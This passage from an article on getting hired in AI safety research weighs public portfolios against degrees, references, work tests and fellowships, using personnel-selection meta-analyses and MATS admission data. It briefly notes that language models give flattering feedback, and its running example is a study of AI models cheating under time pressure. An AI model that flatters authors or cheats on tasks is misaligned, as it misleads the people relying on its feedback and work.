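Private feedback helps with both problems, because someone reads the work before it can do any harm. In the example, if feedback halves the chance of putting an employer off, the value of the linked piece rises from zero to 3 points. Nanda suggests that people who find publishing intimidating start with a private document for friends or collaborators, although he strongly encourages them to publish eventually. He also advises beginners to spend their first few weeks of research on small projects of one to five days without worrying about public output. Someone with no contacts in the field can ask for feedback in one of LessWrong's open threads, or give the draft to a language model.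 Models tend to give flattering feedback, so Nanda recommends telling the model that somebody else wrote the text and asking what that person missed. Feedback from a model might well reveal that the scoring script counts a timeout as cheating, but only if the author gives it the code as well as the prose.

Being wrong does less harm to candidates who state their confidence accurately. If the candidate who ran the deadline study writes that they are about 60% sure the effect is real, and a larger study finds nothing, they made a reasonable guess. If they announced the effect as a fact, the larger study makes them look careless. The uncertainty has to be attached to the claim, so writing "I might be wrong about all of this" at the top of a post doesn't help much if the title is still "Time pressure makes AI models cheat 50% more often".

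Correcting a mistake helps most when the author finds it first or acts within a day or two of hearing about it. It can't help the fourth author much, because they would have to recheck the entire study to find out which parts are true. They might do better to withdraw it and start again.

Nobody seems to have counted how many applicants lost an interview because of a weak post, or how many good candidates went unnoticed because they never posted, so the numbers in the formula are guesses. A careful newcomer with a small, finished project probably risks more by not posting it than by posting it. For someone about to post a paper that an AI agent wrote and they haven't read, waiting a week is clearly the better choice.

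## How does public work compare with degrees, references, tests and fellowships?

An employer who spends an hour reviewing a candidate's posted project could instead spend it marking a test or talking to a former supervisor. Industrial psychologists have studied for decades how well such evidence predicts performance, mostly in ordinary jobs. Alignment organisations have only begun to collect similar data, and their samples are small.

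### What predicts performance in other jobs

Predictive validity is the correlation between a selection measure, such as a test score or an interviewer's rating, and later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the measure predicts performance no better than chance, and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined the existing meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They concluded that psychologists had been overestimating the validity of most common selection methods, typically by 0.10 to 0.20. The table shows their estimates, as given in their 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, beside those Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998.

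| Selection measure | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | 10th percentile across settings | Chance that the better scorer of two is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
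| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

The last column uses the formula 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π to convert each revised correlation *r* into the chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants also performs better. The formula holds if scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Even the best single measure ranks the two applicants in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

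Measures that resemble the job predicted performance better than measures of general traits. In a work sample, the applicant does a piece of the job. A structured interview, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, can come close by asking what people did in similar situations. Sackett and colleagues add that people can improve at work samples and knowledge tests by studying, but cannot as easily change their cognitive ability or personality, which suits self-taught candidates. Years of experience predicted performance very weakly, which also suits them, although general experience is a cruder measure than experience of the work in question.

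The table has no row for degrees, references or portfolios, so it can't directly show how they compare. It also covers measures one at a time, while employers normally combine several. Sackett and colleagues combined six common measures and got a validity of 0.61, which would rank two applicants correctly about 71% of the time. A portfolio can therefore be worth reading even if it predicts less well than a test, as long as it adds something the test misses.

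### Why correlations shrink among people already selected

The revised estimates are lower mainly because of a dispute about range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when researchers can study only people who have already got through selection. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the spread of scores among those selected divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those selected is

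*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with performance across all applicants. If an employer hires the top half on that test alone, the spread of test scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants, and the correlation falls to 0.33. If the employer hires only the top 5%, the spread falls to 37% and the correlation to 0.21. Someone who looked only at the people hired would therefore judge a fairly good test to be poor.

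Psychologists adjust their results upward to correct for the narrower spread of scores among people who were hired. According to Sackett and colleagues, they had been adjusting too much. They based the size of the adjustment on studies that tested applicants, where it is often large. But about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses tested current employees, whom the employer had hired on some other basis. If that basis correlates with the new test at 0.50 or less, and the employer took more than one applicant in ten, the spread of scores on the new test shrinks by no more than about a tenth, so most of the correction was unnecessary.

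Other psychologists objected, among them Ones and Viswesvaran, who think the correction from applicant studies can also apply to current employees. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* answers these critics. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett's group favours correcting whenever the information is available, but says that studies of current employees often don't report how the employer chose them. *Validity of constructed-response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a meta-analysis of a type of admissions test, describes one side of this continuing argument as raising observed correlations by 0 to 30% and the other by 30% to more than 70%. An observed correlation of 0.25 would become at most 0.33 on the first view and could exceed 0.43 on the second.

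The dispute matters most for cognitive tests, whose estimate fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and to 0.23 in a later meta-analysis limited to studies from this century. It matters less here, because work samples have a much higher estimate than years of experience in both sets.

### Is a portfolio a work sample?

Portfolio projects and work samples both show a candidate doing part of the job. In a work sample, the employer also sets the task, the time and the permitted help, so differences between the results mostly reflect differences between the candidates. Suppose two applicants post equally good interpretability projects, but one spent 60 hours working alone and the other spent 400 hours with weekly advice from an experienced researcher. If an employer gave both the same eight-hour test, there would probably be a large gap between their results.

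Different tasks are also hard to mark on one scale. An employer can rank 40 answers to the same question, but has no obvious way to rank a negative result about truth probes against a useful tool for running evaluations. Readers may then go by general impression, as interviewers do without fixed questions. The difference between 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones suggests that employers would learn more by asking the same things about every project, such as whether the author tested the obvious alternative explanation. Nobody seems to have tried this with portfolios and measured the result.

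A portfolio containing a finished three-month project is better evidence of persistence than a two-hour test. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, the level people reach when they are trying their hardest, from typical performance over a long period. Their example of maximum performance is US Army research in the 1980s, in which soldiers did tasks such as fixing a broken radio while an observer filled in a checklist. Most people make an effort for an hour with someone watching, but a research job also requires them to keep going in the seventh week of a project that isn't working. However, candidates post the projects they finished, so an employer doesn't see the ones they gave up on.

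For these reasons, the estimate of 0.33 for work samples doesn't apply to portfolios. A portfolio might predict job performance better than that if the employer reads a project carefully and interviews the candidate about it, or much worse if a recruiter only glances at a link.

### What alignment and related employers have seen

In a comment on Hobbhahn's post about the job market, Neel Nanda wrote that his MATS application included a ten-hour task, which told him vastly more than the CV alone. He accepted many people who looked mediocre on paper and turned down many who looked good. He added that people who screen CVs can easily lean too heavily on credentials.

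Nanda designed the task and was reporting his own impression of how informative it was, so this isn't a measurement of validity. Still, the task changed his decisions, since he accepted so many people with unimpressive CVs. An applicant with the same skills and no chance to do the task would have had to stand out by their CV alone, and a good public project might have been the only sign of ability on it.

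The Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit that supports people trying to do good effectively, published figures from a hiring round for a software engineer. Of 85 applicants, 48 passed the first sift and 45 of those passed a screening interview. Some then withdrew, 35 did a trial task, and 8 passed it. The centre hired three people, about 3.5% of applicants.

Afterwards the centre checked which facts on a CV predicted how far an applicant got. It looked at years of experience, "senior" and "manager" in job titles, time at one of the best-known technology companies, highest degree, and the number of typing errors. None of them clearly predicted success at any stage. The applicants had 9.4 years of experience on average, and each extra year was associated with slightly lower odds of passing the trial task, though this could easily be chance.

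This is encouraging for people with thin CVs, but the sample is too small to show that qualifications don't matter. Only seven applicants had worked at one of the famous companies, and the results are compatible with such a background making the odds of passing the trial 11 times worse or 20 times better. The centre was also predicting success in its own trial task, not in the job, and it did not include public code in the comparison. The round does show that some people with strong CVs failed a realistic task and some with modest CVs passed.

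First impressions of researchers seem unreliable too. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (Chan, 2023) includes a note from an anonymous senior researcher who, before 2021, had met 60 juniors interested in AI safety. The researcher rated how promising each had seemed then and how promising they seemed at the time of the note. The average barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale where most scores fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, so the real first impressions may have been less accurate than these figures suggest.

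Beth Barnes, who then ran the evaluations project that became METR, told Chan that she was often very unsure about candidates even after extended work trials. She mainly wanted to know how fast someone would improve, but a trial showed what they could already do. The results also seemed to depend on whether the person worked from the office and how much attention she had given them.

A portfolio can help show whether a candidate is improving, because forums and repositories date the work. If a candidate's March project has no baselines and their October project has three, the employer has some evidence of growth that no single test could provide. The candidate would have to point this out, since few readers will compare the two projects unprompted.

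### What the MATS data add

The most detailed figures in the field come from an unsigned set of analyses in which MATS (2026) appears to review its own selection of fellows. The admission figures for summer 2026 come from the same set. No signed version seems to be public, and the analyses contain some inconsistencies. They are useful to compare with other evidence, but it would be unwise to base a conclusion on them alone.

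In three successive MATS cohorts, scores on a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78% of the time. Among admitted fellows, however, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, for groups of 57, 70 and 71 fellows, and treats this as strong evidence against using the test in selection.

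Range restriction makes that conclusion less secure. MATS used the test to select these cohorts, so most applicants with low scores never got a mentor's rating. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) describes a related problem in student admissions, where strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another. Suppose a fellowship marks coding and research out of 10 and admits anyone whose marks add up to at least 15. Someone with 6 for coding needs at least 9 for research, while someone with 10 for coding needs only 5. The weaker coders in the programme will then tend to be the better researchers, and mentors may rate them just as highly, so coding ability could matter a great deal and still show no correlation with the ratings.

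However, MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* suggests that the coding test found some people whom the rest of the application undersold. MATS let 14 applicants through to the last stage only because their coding scores were in the top tenth. Mentors' research groups put five of them on their lists of people they wanted, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced by the normal route. This is evidence about whom mentors want at admission, not about how those applicants perform.

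The same analysis shows how much selectors can disagree. Of 23 applicants from Nanda's training programme, 9 passed MATS's scoring and 14 did not. Research groups later wanted 5 of the 9 and 8 of the 14, about the same share of each. Nanda's own research group may have made some of those choices.

MATS also tested how well all its application data predicted mentors' ratings of fellows. The ratings cover skill in the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission, though mentors who gave a high mark for one usually gave high marks for all. The table in MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* shows that the data explained 8, 34 and 26% of the variation in ratings in cohorts of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. The text under the table gives less than 25% for every cohort, and the overview of the whole set gives at most about 25%. Neither matches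 the table.

These figures are respectable by the standards of other jobs, although MATS takes them to mean that selection from applications is mostly noise. Even the best predictor in Sackett's table, with a correlation of 0.42, explains only 18% of the variation in performance. But MATS fitted its formula to the same fellows it then tried to predict, which inflates the result. Seven columns of random numbers fitted this way would explain about 13% of the variation among 55 people, and MATS used at least seven measures for that cohort. Range restriction has the opposite effect, making the applications look less informative than they were. These data don't show which error is larger.

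MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that a reviewer's score for an applicant's publication record was the strongest predictor of whether they published after the fellowship, in the two cohorts that had such a score. That makes sense, since people who have finished and published research are likely to do it again. But only about a dozen of the 87 fellows in the later cohort had published anything by the time of the analysis, and publishing isn't the same as doing good research.

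The other result is less favourable to writing as evidence. MATS has graders assess the research plans that fellows write during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those grades with mentors' ratings. According to the overview, the two agree only weakly, and less in later cohorts. Someone who reads only a document may reach a different view from someone who works with its author every week. However, a plan contains no results, so an employer could learn more from a finished project.

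A test set by outsiders did not agree with MATS's scores either. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one research group in the summer 2026 programme and gave applicants a five-hour engineering test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between test scores and MATS's overall application scores among the 87 people who completed the test. All 87 had already passed several stages, so range restriction is severe here too. The true correlation among those who took the test could be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.26.

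Sackett's estimates, Chan's examples and the MATS data suggest that employers can predict performance only roughly. More specific claims, such as the claim that the coding test is useless, depend on the unsigned analyses and need confirmation from another source.

### What a PhD adds

A PhD shows that someone completed several years of research and satisfied examiners in their field. A portfolio project rarely lasts that long. But the degree may show little about whether the person understands alignment, so an employer who wants evidence of that would have to read what they have written.

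Anthropic says that about half its technical staff have PhDs and that plenty of its staff never went to college, so the degree isn't required. How much a PhD helps depends on the share of applicants who have one, which Anthropic hasn't published. If 20% of applicants have a PhD and half of those hired do, applicants with the degree are four times as likely to get a job as those without it. If half of applicants have one, the two groups are equally likely to be hired.

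PhD holders may also do better because of what they learned or who they already were. An employer doesn't need to know which, but a self-taught candidate considering a doctorate does, because spending several years on one makes sense only if the training or the credential is worth it. Doctoral admissions can also be hasty. Chan reports that first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI programme are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. He thinks educational background, grades and the number of publications are all fairly weak indicators of research success, so his view isn't an argument for posting more papers.

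For someone with a PhD in another field, public alignment work is probably most useful as evidence of a change of direction. An employer would learn more about a physicist from one project on language models than from another physics paper. Someone with no degree has to prove more through their portfolio, and a single short project can't show as much persistence or depth as several years of supervised research.

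### What a reference adds

A former supervisor can describe how a candidate works from day to day, which is why the employers MATS Research interviewed valued a trusted colleague's endorsement above publications. A reference is free, but the candidate first has to spend weeks or months working with the right person. In summer 2026, only 250 of MATS's 2,203 applicants, about 11%, named a referee from an AI safety organisation, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*.

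Research groups wanted 19.6% of those applicants, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Much of that gap comes from differences between the applicants, since many of the others dropped out or failed before submitting any references. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the last stage, knowing whether someone had such a referee predicted who would be wanted only slightly better than a coin toss.

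Referee type is even more weakly linked to later performance. In the one cohort with suitable data, mentors rated the 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation 7.65 out of 10 on average, and the 54 without one 7.31. Referee type did not improve predictions of these ratings once MATS accounted for its reviewers' scores (MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*). Fellows with a referee from academic AI research averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the rest, perhaps because those admitted without such a referee had to be stronger in other ways.

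None of this tests the value of an honest, detailed reference, because MATS recorded where the referee worked and not what they wrote. It does suggest that a referee's affiliation deserves little weight by itself. A specific reference from an unknown engineer who worked on a project with a self-taught candidate may be better evidence than a vague one from someone well known, although employers will find it harder to trust an engineer they don't know.

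### Do fellowships train people or select them?

A fellowship gives an employer several kinds of evidence. The programme chose the candidate from a large pool, a mentor worked with them for months, and they normally have a project to show. Fellows are also paid, so a fellowship costs the candidate much less than three months of independent work.

Fellowships have become harder to get into. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, finds that many fellowships now accept fewer than 3% and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026. A place is therefore stronger evidence of ability than before, but it sets a candidate apart less when so many others have one. Żurek also notes that similar programmes can use different criteria and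 may lose promising applicants more or less at random. Candidates don't usually mention rejections, but if an employer does learn of one, it is weak evidence against the candidate.

Fellowships often cite their alumni's success. MATS, for example, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. The programme added 10 percentage points if 70% of comparable rejected applicants did the same, and 50 if only 30% did. No fellowship appears to have published this comparison.

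Selection seems to explain a good part of the fellows' success. When MATS asked its summer 2023 participants what they might have done without the program, 50% said independent research and 46% said studying on their own (they could choose more than one answer). These people were already likely to enter the field. Some of MATS's other evidence comes from an alumni survey that MATS describes as skewed toward engaged and successful former fellows.

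A fair test of a fellowship's effect would compare people offered a place with applicants who only just missed one. In summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put roughly 63 more people on a waiting list. If 80% of the first group and 70% of those who stayed on the waiting list later worked in the field, the margin of error on that 10-point difference would be about 13 points, so a single cohort couldn't rule out chance. Three cohorts would reduce the margin to about 8 points. The comparison would measure the effect on people near the cut-off, though, and the effect on the best participants might be far larger or smaller.

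An employer can mostly ignore whether MATS trained a person or only identified their existing ability, because either kind of person may be able to do the job. The distinction matters more to someone choosing between applying to MATS and doing a solo project. A solo project can't replace the program if the benefit comes mainly from mentoring, but if it comes mainly from selection, good public work could in principle show the same ability to an employer willing to read it.

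| Evidence | What it shows best | Main cost to the candidate | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public portfolio | Finished work on a question the candidate chose | Unpaid weeks or months | Almost anyone with time and a computer |
| Work test | Skill at a set task, compared with other applicants | Hours or days, sometimes paid | Applicants the employer invites |
| PhD | Years of research under supervision | Several years, usually at low pay | People a university admits |
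| Reference | Everyday working habits | Time spent working with the referee | People who have worked with someone the employer trusts |
| Fellowship | Selection from a large pool, plus a supervised project | Around three months, paid | Often fewer than 5% of applicants |

### Who can afford to produce the evidence

In principle almost anyone can build a portfolio, but in practice many people lack the time. Suppose a convincing project takes 400 hours. Someone living on savings or with their parents can finish it in ten weeks of full-time work. Someone with a job and children who has six free hours a week needs about 67 weeks, and by then other researchers may have answered the question. Even if the two projects were equally good, an employer couldn't tell from the work that one of them took far more determination.

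MATS lists several funders, including Coefficient Giving and Manifund, that give grants for independent research or for time to build skills. A newcomer still has to persuade the funder, probably with some of the same evidence that an employer would want. Paid work tests are fairer in that they pay candidates for their time, but candidates are offered one only after they pass the CV screen.

Computing costs are another barrier. MATS gave each fellow in its summer 2026 programme a computing budget of $12,000, which few people could afford themselves. A newcomer can do good work on small open models for very little money, and a coding agent may now cost more than the experiments. But readers may discount a result because it was tested on only one small model, even when the author could afford nothing else. If the write-up states the budget, an employer can judge what the candidate did with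 it.

Most of this writing is in English, and people who learned the language late are at a disadvantage on forums where readers value precise and fluent argument. Experiments by Cowgill and colleagues on writers from non-English-speaking countries suggest that AI tools can remove much of this disadvantage, but LessWrong's rules on AI text restrict this kind of help. The MATS overview also finds that applicants whose text looked more AI-written did worse in summer 2026, and recommends a clearer policy for fairness. A candidate can write in simple English and ask a model to point out errors without rewriting the text, although the result may still look less impressive than a native speaker's.

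Like company engineers whose code is private, people in government or computer security often can't show their work. A civil servant who has spent three years testing models for dangerous abilities may have published nothing, and an employer who screens on public work will overlook them. An employer who uses a work test can judge them on the same task as every other applicant.

Tests have fairness problems too. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley rejected Scott Emmons for an internship before he became a PhD student there. He told Chan that he doesn't shine when he has to solve problems on the spot. Public work suits people like him because they can take as long as they need. In the US data that Sackett and colleagues use, Black candidates score on average 0.67 standard deviations below White candidates on work samples, so only about a quarter of Black candidates score above the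 White average. The gap for structured interviews is 0.23 standard deviations. No comparable figure exists for portfolios, so an employer that replaced tests with public work could not assume its hiring had become fairer.
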